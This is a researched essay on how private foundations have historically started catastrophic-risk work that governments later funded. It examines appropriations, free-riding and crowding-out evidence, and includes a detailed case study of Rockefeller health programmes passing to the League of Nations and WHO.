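# Philanthropy as a precursor to state funding of catastrophic risk reduction

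## What it means for a government to take over philanthropic work

Several programmes that protect people against very large disasters began with private money. Donors funded early work on epidemic disease, crop failure, loose nuclear weapons and asteroids, and governments later began funding much of it. The question now is whether the same will happen with artificial intelligence (AI), where charities were funding safety research years before any government had an office for it.

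A handoff, as used here, happens when a government starts to pay for or run work that private donors first funded. The term refers only to the order of events, so the donors' money may or may not have caused the government to act. It excludes cases where firms took over the work, as when commercial banks moved into microlending after charities had shown that small loans to poor people could be profitable.

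A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a national or global scale, often one that is unlikely in any given year. A section of the U.S. Code that Congress passed in December 2022 defines a narrower term, "global catastrophic risk", as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden changes to the climate, and dangers from emerging technologies. The broader definition suits the older cases better because it can include a famine confined to one country, which the statutory definition could exclude.

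### Where a foundation's money comes from

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, a family or a small group of donors. The accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies contrasts it with a public charity, which has broad public support and typically runs its own programmes. A charity's name does not reliably show which type it is. The B612 Foundation, for example, which works on asteroids, depends on continuing donations.

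A donor usually gives a foundation a large sum, which the foundation invests as an endowment and uses to fund grants. The donor gets a tax deduction, and the endowment grows mostly untaxed. The political theorist Rob Reich concludes in Boston Review that taxpayers bear part of the cost of every foundation. He puts the cost of all American tax subsidies for charitable giving in 2011 at an estimated 53.7 billion dollars. So even before a government takes over a foundation's work, some of the money behind that work is tax the state chose not to collect.

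Since the Tax Reform Act of 1969, American private foundations have also had to spend a minimum each year. Bloomberg Tax's *Private Foundations* puts this minimum at generally 5 percent of the market value of the assets a foundation does not use directly for its charitable work. A foundation with a billion dollars invested must therefore pay out about 50 million a year, though Reich notes that its own running costs count towards the total. According to the US Internal Revenue Service's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that falls short owes 30 percent of the missing amount, and a further 100 percent if it does not make up the difference within 90 days of being notified. A foundation may set money aside for a long project for up to 60 months, and may carry an excess payout forward for five years.

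The payout rule sets how much a foundation must give, but the foundation chooses the recipients. It can support nuclear security for thirty years and then stop without breaking any rule, as long as it still gives the required total to some charitable purpose.

A board of trustees makes that choice, and it may include the donor and the donor's relatives. When Reich wrote, in the early 2010s, the Gates Foundation's board consisted of Bill and Melinda Gates, Bill's father and the investor Warren Buffett. Reich quotes the judge Richard Posner, who called the perpetual foundation "a completely irresponsible institution, answerable to nobody". A reply to Reich, Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, argues that this view of accountability is too formal, because informal pressures work on foundations as they do on unelected federal judges. Such pressures may work, but voters still cannot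 remove a trustee, and the founder's wishes can bind the institution long after the founder's death.

### Where a government's money comes from

An American agency can spend only what Congress allows. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, describes two steps. Congress first passes an authorisation, a law that sets up an agency or programme and defines what it may do. It then passes an appropriation, a law that lets the agency commit and pay out money, usually for a set period. An authorisation can be permanent, but Congress takes up appropriations every year.

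Congress may authorise a programme and then appropriate less than the authorised amount, or nothing, even where the authorising law specifies "not less than" a certain sum. The agency generally cannot make up the gap with money that Congress gave it for something else. Congress may also keep funding a programme after its authorisation has expired, and the appropriation alone is then enough legal basis for the programme to continue.

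The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* puts spending under the 12 annual appropriation acts at about one-third of the federal total. Much of the rest, such as Social Security pensions, is paid under standing law without a fresh vote. Congress funds NASA, the Pentagon's weapons-security programmes and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre through the annual acts, so philanthropic work handed to any of them would depend on a yearly funding decision.

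Congress often makes its funding decisions late. As of 30 November 2026, two months into the 2027 fiscal year, none of the 12 appropriations bills had become law. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still in Dispute* (IBTimes UK). A temporary measure was keeping the government open until 11 December. Funding had already lapsed twice that year, according to Trapnell (2026) in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. The first lapse began in January and ended on 3 February, and the second affected only the Department of Homeland Security, from 14 February to 30 April.

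Congress usually gets past such deadlines with a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at existing funding levels for some weeks or months. This protects programmes already in the budget but does little for a new one, whose existing level is zero. Its supporters must win a special exception or wait. Congress can also pass a supplemental appropriation mid-year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* describes these as typically a response to urgent and unanticipated needs, such as natural disasters, so the money tends to come after the disaster has happened.

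Government funding has the advantage of scale. American foundations gave an estimated $117.15 billion in 2025, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Federal spending was $6.8 trillion in the 11 months from October 2025 to August 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office estimate reported in The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). At that rate, a year of giving by all American foundations, for every cause, would cover about six days of federal spending, or roughly seventeen days of the third that Congress votes on annually.

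### Four forms of handoff

Governments take over charitable work in different ways, and it helps to keep four of them apart.

- The state absorbs an organisation or its programme. Charities, orphanages and church schools ran the first American kindergartens, and city school boards then folded kindergarten classes into the public schools.
- The state builds its own version. NASA is building a space telescope to find dangerous asteroids, a job for which the B612 Foundation had planned a telescope of its own.
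- The state joins as a co-funder and becomes the majority. Andrew Carnegie's gifts for public libraries stirred a demand for state and local money, as Reich tells it, and taxpayers now meet most of the cost.
- The state adopts only the idea. India's central government issued guidelines in 2013 that followed the core of a teaching method from Pratham, an education charity.

Government can take over philanthropic work almost completely, as happened with kindergartens. By the First World War, public kindergartens had almost 19 times as many pupils as private ones, according to an article on nonprofit strategy in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The article calls this outcome "government adoption" and treats it as one of six "endgames" a nonprofit might plan for. It adds that the nonprofit can stay on as an adviser or contractor after adoption.

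Few handoffs to government are this complete. *Leveraging Government Partnerships for Scaled Impact* (Worsham, Langsam and Martin, 2018) draws on interviews at eleven nonprofit or part-commercial organisations and a survey of more than a hundred. Adoption by government was the most common goal, and every organisation surveyed was pursuing more than one kind of partnership. One of the eleven, the health charity Partners In Health, had passed primary care in a rural district of Rwanda to the government and moved on to cancer and other diseases. It had not fully left any country, and did not expect to be able to leave one soon without serious consequences. Since the study's funders and partners picked the eleven as leaders in their field, the typical handoff is probably even less complete.

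### Four questions to ask of any case

A claim that "the government took it over" can mean several things, and the answers to four questions separate them:

1. Who pays now?
2. Who does the work?
3. Whose design is in use?
4. Is there a legal duty to continue?

Paying for a service is different from running it, though the two are easily confused. Worsham and colleagues describe a contract under which California's social services department paid the nonprofit Code for America to run GetCalFresh, a service that helps people get food stamps. In South Africa, the charity mothers2mothers managed its own "Mentor Mothers", who advised women about HIV, while the government let them work in public clinics. Both arrangements could be called a "government partnership", though only California had taken on the cost.

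The question about design matters most when a government builds its own version or borrows an idea. The charity may then receive no money or contract, and any influence it still has is in the specification of a telescope or the wording of a guideline. This influence is easy to overstate, and Worsham and colleagues say only that India's change of policy was due "in part" to Pratham's evidence and advocacy.

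Malawi's government took over a telephone health line in stages. The nonprofit VillageReach developed the line, first for mothers in one rural district and then for callers across the country with almost any health question. In February 2018 the health minister unveiled a plaque on the government building that would house it. VillageReach staff, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, admit that the line moved onto government property a year before anyone had settled its budgets, and that creating ministry posts for its workers took longer than they had expected. The ministry later took over running the service, and the workers drew their first government pay, which Million Lives Club's *Creating Sustainable Solutions with Government* calls the final milestone.

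By then the ministry employed the staff and ran the service, which VillageReach had designed. The bill was split, because the telecoms company Airtel had agreed in 2015 to pay for incoming calls. Airtel's promise was based on a memorandum of understanding, which is much weaker than a statute.

### A speech, a budget line and a law

The actual handoff in Malawi came more than a year after the plaque. A minister's speech can matter, since officials and donors adjust their plans to it, but it pays nobody and the next minister can ignore it. A government's pledge to an international fund is much the same until the money arrives.

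A budget line goes further because it pays for staff and equipment, but it runs out. In the American system, a programme with an appropriation and no other legal footing ends when the money does, so its opponents can end it by preventing a vote to renew the funding.

A law that orders an agency to do something is harder to undo. Saturno explains that an agency's statutory duties remain when Congress merely fails to provide enough money, even if the agency cannot carry them out. The 2022 law on global catastrophic risk, for example, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment of such risks, with a report to Congress within a year and another every ten years. On Saturno's account, that duty remained throughout the weeks in 2026 when the department had no appropriation.

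A permanent legal duty may require only minor work, such as a report once a decade, which costs little and protects nobody directly. A programme with a generous budget but no statute behind it may do far more while it lasts. Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on a task that an earlier law requires, which stops the work without repealing the law. A takeover is therefore firmest when a law requires substantial work and appropriations continue after the programme's first sponsors have left office.

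### The cases, in order of date

From 1909 the Rockefeller philanthropies paid for disease control and later for crop research, fields in which the World Health Organization and CGIAR, an international network of farm research centres, now work. From 1983 the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation paid for studies of nuclear danger that preceded the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Since 2001 donors have funded further nuclear work alongside that government effort, and MacArthur has left the field. The B612 Foundation, founded in 2002, planned a telescope called Sentinel to find asteroids before NASA began building its own. In the years before COVID-19, foundations paid for pandemic preparedness work, and governments adopted some of it. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a vaccine fund with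 origins in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, gets money from the Gates Foundation, the British foundation Wellcome and national governments. Also from about 2014, donors paid for research on AI safety and later for tests of AI models for dangerous abilities, which government institutes in Britain and the United States took up from 2023.

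## Why foundations might start what governments continue

Economists class protection against catastrophe as a public good because nobody can be excluded from it and protecting one person does not reduce the protection available to others. A telescope that finds a dangerous asteroid in time protects people even in countries that paid nothing for the telescope. Each country therefore has a reason to free-ride by letting others pay.

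Suppose a programme costs 100 million dollars and lowers the chance of a global disaster by one in a thousand. The disaster would do a trillion dollars of damage, so the programme prevents a billion dollars of damage on average, ten times its cost. If the world were made up of twenty equal countries, each would get 50 million dollars of that benefit. That is half of what the programme costs, so no country would have a selfish reason to pay for it alone. If all twenty paid 5 million, each would gain 45 million after its contribution. But a country that expected the other nineteen to fund the programme would gain more by paying nothing.

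A large country might act alone and still spend too little. A country that would suffer a quarter of the damage gains 250 million dollars from the programme, so it would pay for it. The same country would decline an extension that costs another 100 million and is worth 300 million to the world, because its own share of the benefit is only 75 million. The original programme is worth about twelve cents, on average, to each of the world's eight billion people.

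*The Free Rider as a Basis for Government Intervention* (Pasour, 1981) describes how economists extend this reasoning to charity. Each donor can hold back and rely on the rest, which economists commonly treat as a reason for the state to step in. Taxation solves the problem among a country's own citizens, who cannot opt out, but it does nothing about the other nineteen countries. The economist Richard Stroup argues that free-riding is inherent in politics as well. A voter who spends a week studying pandemic policy gives up the whole week but shares any improvement with everyone, so few voters do it.

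Terms of office are also short compared with the usual time between rare disasters. A disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has about a 4 percent chance in a four-year term, so an official who spends money to guard against it will probably leave office with nothing visible to show for it.

Some of this arithmetic does not apply to foundations. A foundation must give away a minimum amount each year anyway, and its trustees may count benefits to everybody. They can therefore value the programme at ten dollars for every dollar spent, though they may prefer to fund something else.

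### The discovery argument and its relatives

Rob Reich criticizes foundations' tax privileges, but he also defends foundations on two grounds in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013). His pluralism argument is that foundations spread out the power to decide which public goods get money, and so weaken government orthodoxy. His discovery argument is that foundations can work over longer periods than firms or elected officials, and can take risks with social policy that neither would routinely take. Elected governments can then adopt the experiments that succeed.

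The argument depends on governments being poor at running such experiments themselves. *Open to Experimentation* (Millsap and Chilson, 2021) reviews a book on science funding that argues officials face anger from the press and constituents when a project goes wrong, but get little reward from government when a risky one succeeds. Firms are less willing than foundations to wait for late returns from basic research. Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines*, a reply to Reich, adds that legislators favour the present, citing their stopgap bills and continuing resolutions. It accepts that foundations should outlast election cycles, but not that this justifies letting them exist forever.

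These arguments concern what foundations are free to do. A board that nobody can vote out is free to fund a twenty-year experiment, but also to choose a safe and popular cause every year.

Joel Fleishman's book *The Foundation* (2007) offers evidence that some boards have used this freedom. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Practical Look at Foundation Practices*, Fleishman shows that foundations started much of what Americans now take for granted in the nonprofit world, partly by creating institutions and investing in people. He also devotes a section to failures. On this account, a foundation supplies risk capital for social purposes, much as a venture investor does for new firms, and should expect to lose some of it. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Foundation vs Great Philanthropic Mistakes* pairs the book with one by Martin Morse Wooster, whose judgements on philanthropy's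 successes and failures are sometimes the opposite of Fleishman's. Collections of cases can show that foundations sometimes start important things, but they don't measure how often this happens.

Mark Kramer, a consultant to foundations, complained in his 2009 Stanford Social Innovation Review article *Catalytic Philanthropy* that most donors choose a charity, write a cheque and leave the problem to the charity. Most American nonprofits were too small for that to work, since 90 percent had budgets under 500,000 dollars. Kramer defines catalytic philanthropy by four practices: donors take responsibility for results, mobilise a campaign, use every available tool (including lobbying and lawsuits), and produce knowledge that others can act on. This report uses the term to mean giving that aims to change what governments or markets do, rather than to pay for a service indefinitely.

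One of Kramer's examples is Bob Pattillo, a property developer who wanted more microlending in Arab countries. Pattillo's foundation had the literature translated into Arabic, organised a conference, built up the region's only coordinating body and took research to the large funders. It spent about 400,000 dollars a year for seven years, and the number of borrowers rose from 40,000 to 3 million. Kramer credits the foundation but does not estimate how much lending would have grown without it. His main example, an advertising campaign against methamphetamine in Montana, has the same weakness. Meth use and related crime fell after the campaign began, and Montana went from fifth to 39th among American states for meth abuse, but Kramer does not separate the campaign's effect from other possible causes.

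A writer in Alliance magazine accepts Kramer's four principles but rejects the top-down model he builds on them. Kramer later became less hopeful, writing with Steve Phillips that strategic philanthropy had grown in scale and sophistication but had not improved conditions at a national level, according to the summary on Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Mark Kramer* page.

### Six channels from a foundation to a government

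Foundations can pay for new knowledge. In 2004 the Pew Charitable Trusts commissioned a study that concluded preschool for poor children would return $16 for each dollar spent. Kramer reports that advocates used it to argue for state money, and that state spending on prekindergarten rose from $2.9 billion to $4.8 billion between 2005 and 2008. A study costs little compared with the spending it may influence, and any government can use it without a contract or a partnership. That also makes its influence hard to trace, since legislators may cite a study to support something they already meant to do.

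When a foundation funds a working pilot, officials can inspect its costs and see what fails. Funding training takes longer to produce results. An agency that receives money for a new programme has to hire staff who understand the subject, and a foundation that paid for fellowships ten years earlier will have trained some of them.

Convening means bringing together people who would otherwise work apart. In Cincinnati, two foundations helped to form Strive, a network of more than 300 schools, charities, funders and other organisations. Kramer describes its leaders meeting every two weeks, with no extra money on offer, to agree on measures of progress. Convening can also put experts in front of legislators, as in the briefings that preceded the Nunn-Lugar programme.

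A challenge grant is a gift that the donor pays only if others, in this case governments, contribute a stated amount. Donors used one to bring about an international bank of nuclear fuel. A government would decline, for example, to build a 100 million dollar project that is worth only 80 million to it. If a donor offers 30 million on condition that the government pays the other 70 million, the government gets something worth 80 million for 70 million and has a reason to accept. It cannot free-ride on the gift, because it loses the donor's money if it doesn't contribute. But if the government would have built the project anyway, the donor has only saved it 30 million dollars.

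Advocacy is the most direct channel, but American tax law largely bars private foundations from lobbying. Pew converted itself into a public charity, which allowed it to lobby. To campaign for stricter fuel standards, it gathered research, polling, and testimony from chief executives and military leaders, and placed 85 editorials and paid advertisements in the three weeks before the Senate voted. In December 2007, Congress passed a law that raised average standards for the first time in 32 years. Kramer calls the campaign "instrumental", though many other groups in Pew's coalition were pressing for the same bill.

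### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a government could introduce a new method of disease surveillance nationally for 1 billion dollars. The benefits would be worth 3 billion dollars if it worked and nothing if it failed. Experts put the chance of success at one in four.

Suppose a method of reducing risk would cost a government 1 billion dollars and has a one in four chance of working, in which case its benefits would be worth 3 billion. Without a pilot, the average benefit is 750 million, which is less than the cost, so the government should not introduce the method. Now suppose a foundation first spends 20 million on a pilot that shows whether the method works. The government then has a one in four chance of a net gain of 2 billion, and spends nothing if the method fails. The average gain is 500 million, or 480 million after the cost of the pilot. All of this gain comes from the government's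 ability to introduce the method only if it works.

Real pilots are sometimes wrong. If this one detects a good method 80 percent of the time and makes a bad one look good 20 percent of the time, the average gain from running it falls from 500 million to 250 million. A pilot is also worth less when officials are already nearly certain of the outcome. If they put the chance of success at 90 percent, even a perfect pilot would add only 100 million.

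Pilot programs are harder to evaluate when they aim to prevent rare catastrophes. A school can find out within a few years whether children learn to read, but nobody can wait for pandemics to learn whether surveillance prevents them. A pilot can show that laboratories report faster or that a telescope finds faint objects, but funders must infer whether these results lower the risk.

This calculation also raises a problem for the discovery argument. A pilot that costs 20 million dollars and gains the government 500 million is worth funding for the government too, so it is unclear why a foundation should pay for it. Reich would answer that officials fear the three failures in four. If they are less timid than he supposes, the government would have paid for the pilot itself, and the foundation's gift only saved it 20 million dollars.

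### The theory that governments free-ride

Economists usually study the reverse question, which is how government funding affects private giving. Crowding out happens when one funder's money causes another to give less, and crowding in when it causes another to give more. Andreoni (2019), in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, sets out the basic hypothesis that if people care only about their own consumption and the total a charity has to spend, they will withdraw a dollar of their own for every dollar of tax money the charity receives. Andreoni adds that the hypothesis weakens quickly under more realistic assumptions, such as that donors enjoy the act of giving.

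Foundation spending can also replace government spending. If a government wants 100 million dollars spent on vaccine research and sees a foundation spend 30 million, it can cut its own share to 70 million. Vaccine research then gains nothing, and the foundation has in effect paid for whatever the government does with the money it saved. Some donors whose wealth comes from AI may be rich enough to pay for decades, which could let a government delay its own funding for that long.

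In *Does the Government Free Ride?*, Becker and Lindsay (1994) asked whether governments spend less when private donors give more. Sav (2012), in *Government Free Riding in the Public Provision of Higher Education*, used data on more than 1,000 American public colleges and universities and estimated that each dollar of private gifts displaced 83 cents of state funding. The figure was 71 cents for research universities and $1.10 for two-year colleges. Sav compares the overall figure with 45 cents in the 1960s and $1.07 in the 1980s.

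Sav's estimates differ between his papers. His earlier *Private Giving Crowding Government Funding in Public Higher Education* (2010) found that each private dollar displaced 43 cents of state funding overall. It also found crowding in at two-year colleges and at those whose highest degree is a master's, where state funding rose by 32 to 92 cents per private dollar. Two years later, Sav found crowding out at both types. Research universities are the only type for which the papers agree even on the direction of the effect, and they are also the closest to the research that foundations fund.

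The evidence is even weaker outside higher education. Heutel (2014), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, followed nearly 30,000 American social-service charities through their tax returns from 1998 to 2003. Donations and grants can rise together because more people need help, so Heutel looked for variables that should affect one but not the other. He used the level of a state's welfare payments to individuals for government grants, and membership dues for private donations. Dues pay for benefits such as newsletters, so a government should ignore them.

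An extra dollar of government grants brought in roughly 10 to 30 cents of private donations, though most of the estimates fell just short of statistical significance. The effect was larger for young charities and disappeared for the oldest. Heutel takes this as a sign that donors treat a grant as evidence of quality when they do not yet know the charity.

Heutel finds no evidence that private gifts affect government funding, which is the direction that matters for handoffs, but this does not show that there is no effect. Four of his six estimates pointed to crowding out, though only one of those was statistically significant, and two pointed to crowding in. Dues predicted donations poorly, which makes all six estimates unreliable. Heutel suggests that foundations investigate charities more carefully than individuals do, so governments might learn more from their grants. He could not test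 this because the tax returns combine foundations' grants with gifts from individuals.

Newer studies mostly concern other directions of influence. In *Research Grants Crowding out and Crowding in Donations to Higher Education*, Gannaway, Heutel and Price (2023) examined every private donation to one large public university from 1938 to 2012. Research grants from the US National Science Foundation increased the number of donations but reduced their average size. In *Financial Disclosure by Contractors and Government Funding Allocation*, Chi (2026) found that federal grants to public research universities fell relative to grants to private ones after the public universities had to disclose more about their finances. Federal agencies apparently respond to new information about the institutions they fund, as Heutel's suggestion requires. In *Government Expenditures and Philanthropic Donations*,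 de Wit (2017) reports that systematic reviews find widely different results for the effect of government spending on giving.

None of these studies fits a handoff well. They cover colleges and charities in fields where governments already spend, so a cut in that spending can be measured. When a foundation starts something new, the government has no contribution to cut, so it would free-ride by delaying its own funding. Heutel's method would also miss a government that ignored the charity and built its own version, as NASA did with its asteroid telescope.

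### The democratic objection

If the discovery argument is right and governments do adopt what foundations start, some critics would find that more worrying than free-riding, because rich people would be setting public priorities without a mandate. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* quotes Reich himself making this point: "Foundations are plutocratic. We should not pretend otherwise." The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Renaissance Man on a Mission* (2006) reports that Fleishman, a supporter of foundations, called them "the least accountable major institutions in America".

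The objection is stronger when the gift goes to the state itself. Lemos and Charles point out in *Patriotic Philanthropy?* that American law forbids officials to accept gifts from outsiders, to keep private agendas out of public decisions, yet allows the same outsiders to pay the government to carry out a project they favour. A challenge grant is somewhat similar, because it makes only the donor's chosen project cheaper for the government.

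Defenders can reply that the missing check comes when a government adopts the programme. A foundation's pilot binds nobody, and elected representatives have to vote to fund the programme if it is to grow. They can refuse, amend it or later repeal it.

The reply is strongest where officials see the results, compare the programme with alternatives and can decline it without penalty. It is weaker where the donor has also paid for the studies, the experts and the campaign, because the legislature then chooses among options that one donor largely shaped. It also does not cover the years before any vote, or work that no government ever takes up.

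Eugenics is the hardest case for having foundations start what governments continue. The New Atlantis article *Philanthropy's Original Sin* describes the movement as American philanthropy's first great global success. The early Carnegie and Rockefeller foundations backed it, and it inspired programmes around the world, with the gravest consequences in Nazi Germany. Elected legislatures in many American states spread the harm by passing compulsory sterilisation laws. The article explains that eugenics was part of the progressive movement of its day. Voters and donors shared the error, so voting was a poor check on it.

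### Observations that would favour each theory

The discovery argument and the free-riding theory predict different things about the same gift.

| Observation | If governments adopt discoveries | If governments free-ride |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total spending on the problem | Rises by much more than the gift | Barely changes, or rises late |
| Timing of public money | Follows the pilot's results | Follows news that donors are leaving |
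| Failed pilots | Governments decline to copy them | Results matter little to the decision |
| Similar problems without a donor | Governments neglect them for longer | Governments fund them sooner |

The last row is the most useful because it also helps test a third possibility, that the donor made no difference. A government that meant to act anyway would also raise its spending after a pilot, so it would look like an adopter on the first two rows. But it would also have acted at about the same time on a similar problem that had no foundation funding.

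Failed pilots are also revealing, because a government that copies the successes and rejects the failures is using the information the foundation paid for. Such rejections are hard to find, partly because foundations' failures rarely appear in print.

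## Rockefeller health and farming programmes passed to WHO and CGIAR, 1909 to 1971

The Rockefeller Foundation planned from the start for governments to take over its health work. In 1909 the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller paid for a campaign against hookworm in the American South, and in 1913 his new Foundation set up a department to do the same abroad, best known by its final name, the International Health Division. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Start of Something Big*, the department's first director, Wickliffe Rose, worked on the principles that public health was a function of government, that the Foundation's aid was temporary, and that every grant should create or strengthen a government health agency.

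### Why they began with hookworm

Hookworm larvae live in soil contaminated with human faeces. They enter through bare skin, usually between the toes, and travel to the intestine, where the adult worms suck blood. The infection causes anaemia, tiredness and stunted growth but rarely kills. A dose of medicine followed by a purgative expelled the worms within a day or so, and shoes and latrines prevented reinfection.

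These features made hookworm good publicity. A health officer could show villagers the worm under a microscope, cure people in front of their neighbours, and then argue for a permanent health department. *How the Struggle for Public Health in the Jim Crow South* points out that other diseases killed more southerners. Latrines also helped against some of those diseases.

According to Birn's *Public health or public menace?* (1996), the southern campaign covered eleven states and cost about 800,000 dollars. It relied on local governments and boards of health from the beginning. Some southerners resented it, and *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* records a rumour that the advice to wear shoes was a ruse to sell them.

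The campaign closed in 1914 without eradicating hookworm, but it may have done a lot of good. *Deworming and Development* describes a later study that used census data to compare parts of the South with more and less hookworm, before and after the campaign. Children in the badly affected places gained in literacy and school attendance, and later in income. The estimates imply that persistent infection in childhood cut adult income by 40 percent. Other improvements in the worst-affected places during those years could account for part of the gain.

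### How a declining-share agreement worked

By 1924 the hookworm campaigns had reached 52 countries. The Foundation usually asked the host government to share the cost, and in Mexico it wrote its own departure into the budget. The Mexican agreement of 1923 went through these steps:

1. Rose approached the head of Mexico's health department, but insisted that Mexico formally request the help.
2. Mexico accepted a list of conditions. It would provide an office and clinics, pay its own officials, waive customs fees and supply the Foundation's representative with a chauffeured car.
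3. The Foundation paid 80 percent of the budget in the first year and 20 percentage points less in each year that followed.
4. In 1926 the Foundation put Mexican doctors in charge of the travelling treatment teams.
5. In the fifth year the health department absorbed the campaign and paid for all of it.

Birn gives the budget as 24,000 dollars. If that was the figure for each year, the payments would have been as follows.

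| Year of the agreement | Foundation's share | Foundation pays | Mexico pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | $19,200 | $4,800 |
| 2 | 60% | $14,400 | $9,600 |
| 3 | 40% | $9,600 | $14,400 |
| 4 | 20% | $4,800 | $19,200 |
| 5 | 0% | $0 | $24,000 |

Over the five years the Foundation would have paid 48,000 of the 120,000 dollars, or 40 percent. Mexico's contribution rose by the same modest amount each year, so it never had to pay the whole sum at once. By the last year the campaign also had Mexican employees and patients, which made it awkward to close.

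The Foundation's representative kept control of nearly all decisions on budget, staff and planning, even for the period when Mexico would pay for everything. The head office wanted Mexican doctors to learn the routine work "so they can take it over when we leave", as the official Frederick Russell put it.

The Foundation launched a hookworm campaign in Mexico even though its own survey had found that the disease was a minor problem there. Because of fighting in Veracruz, the campaign began in Tlaxcala, a state with almost no hookworm. Birn (2008), in *Revolución nada más*, counts more than 300,000 treatments and 15,000 new latrines between 1924 and 1928. To reach those numbers, the teams stopped testing people before giving them a toxic drug. A few patients died, most of them small children, and campaign staff tried to keep the deaths quiet.

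Other governments declined to pay. The Foundation's overseas work began in 1914 in British Guiana, where it expected the colony to build latrines and a health service, but colonial officials thought such a rich donor could cover everything. The Foundation began intensive work in Madras in 1922, but the colonial government would not fund sanitation, and the campaign ended by 1928 with mixed results. Afterwards, the Foundation took hookworm campaigns only to places that already had latrines. Paying a falling share of the costs therefore worked only with a government that already wanted a health service.

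Mexico wanted rural health services and would probably have built them without the Rockefeller Foundation. It had sent out travelling health teams during the revolution, and in the late 1920s its health department drew up a plan for permanent rural clinics at the same time as the Foundation did. Without the Foundation, the services might have come later and given more attention to water and sewers, which Mexico's own planner wanted to include.

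That planner, Miguel Bustamante, had studied in the United States on a Rockefeller fellowship. The fellowships may have mattered more than the hookworm budget. By 1940, 36 of 39 Mexican fellows worked for the government, many in senior posts. When the Foundation helped open permanent health units after 1927, it paid only 10 percent of their budget but specified the services they would offer.

### Yellow fever and the 17D vaccine

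The Foundation did not bargain over yellow fever, because the disease threatened international shipping. From 1921 to 1924 it spent more than 100,000 dollars a year in Mexico and paid almost the whole cost. Its teams drained standing water, oiled it, or stocked it with fish that eat mosquito larvae. By the end of 1922 the only infected areas left in the Americas appeared to be eastern Mexico and a strip of the Brazilian coast, according to a summary of the Foundation's annual report in *The Outlawry of Disease* (The Hospital and Health Review, 1923).

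This success did not last. *Review of Work in 1928*, the Foundation president's yearly account (Vincent 1929), has a chapter called "Yellow Fever in Revolt" and another on Noguchi and Young, two researchers who died while studying the disease. Scientists later learned that forest monkeys also carry the virus, so clearing mosquitoes from ports could never have eliminated it.

A yellow fever vaccine could protect people wherever the virus survived. In the Foundation's New York laboratories, Max Theiler and his colleagues grew a strain from a West African patient through a long series of tissue cultures until it no longer caused serious illness but still produced immunity. They reported the weakened strain, 17D, in 1937, and large-scale vaccination began in Brazil the next year. In 1942, batches made with human blood serum gave hepatitis to tens of thousands of American soldiers, and the producers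 stopped using the serum. Manufacturers, including a Brazilian government institute, still make yellow fever vaccine from 17D.

### Paying for the League of Nations' health work

In the 1920s the Foundation also began to fund the Health Organisation of the League of Nations, which tracked epidemics and set standards for vaccines and serums. The League, formed after the First World War, was short of money, and the United States had refused to join it.

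Weinding (2000), in *La Fundación Rockefeller y el Organismo de Salud*, puts the Foundation's contribution at more than a third of the Health Organisation's budget. Tournès (2017), in *American membership of the League of Nations*, counts at least 2 million dollars between 1922 and 1937 and finds that American money reached 40 percent of the budget in some years. The 40 percent figure leaves out salaries, so the American share of the full cost was lower.

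Some projects depended almost completely on the Foundation. The League created an epidemiological intelligence service in 1921 to collect reports of outbreaks and pass them to national health authorities, but gave it hardly any money. In 1924 the Foundation supplied 92 percent of the service's budget. The number of national and local administrations sending in statistics rose from 62 that year to 116 in 1926, covering two-thirds of the world's population. Foundation grants usually ran for three to five years, whereas member states voted their contributions annually, so the service could plan ahead only with the Foundation's money.

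The Foundation was also working against the policy of the American government, which preferred an older health office in Paris and lobbied for it to collect the world's epidemic data. The Foundation paid for the League to open a bureau in Singapore that sent reports from Asia to Geneva by radio, and countries gradually began sending their data to the League instead. By the end of the 1920s the American government had dropped its support for the Paris office.

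In the early 1930s the Foundation looked for a way to stop funding the League's health body. Its officers argued, in Weindling's account, that the body was much like any national health ministry and so should get only temporary help. Ludwik Rajchman, who ran it, replied that its responsibility for human welfare and preventing war made it a special case. The Foundation kept paying for epidemiological intelligence until 1937. Governments grew more reluctant to raise their contributions. They may have been relying on the Foundation's money, but the Depression had also hurt their budgets, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

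### What the World Health Organization inherited

Time reported that the Second World War left the League's health body with a staff of eleven, who were still publishing its bulletin from Geneva. The World Health Organization (WHO) replaced it in 1948. WHO took over its work on epidemic reports, vaccine standards, health statistics and publications, according to The Spectator's *The World's Health*, written that year. Rockefeller money had helped to build several of these services, and governments now paid for them through WHO, which had its own treaty and compulsory dues.

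People the Foundation had supported were prominent in WHO, though the Foundation's staff did not transfer as a group. The first president of WHO's assembly was Andrija Štampar, a Yugoslav health reformer whose work the Foundation had backed in the 1920s. WHO also adopted the Foundation's practice of targeting one disease at a time, most clearly in the malaria eradication programme it began in 1955.

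The International Health Division itself never became part of WHO. The Foundation attended the 1946 founding conference only as an observer, and in 1951 it merged the Division into another of its departments. By then the Division had allocated more than 94 million dollars, about 2.5 million a year on average. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *From The Archives* puts WHO's expected cost for 1949 at about 5 million, so governments were planning to spend roughly twice the Division's yearly average, before allowing for inflation.

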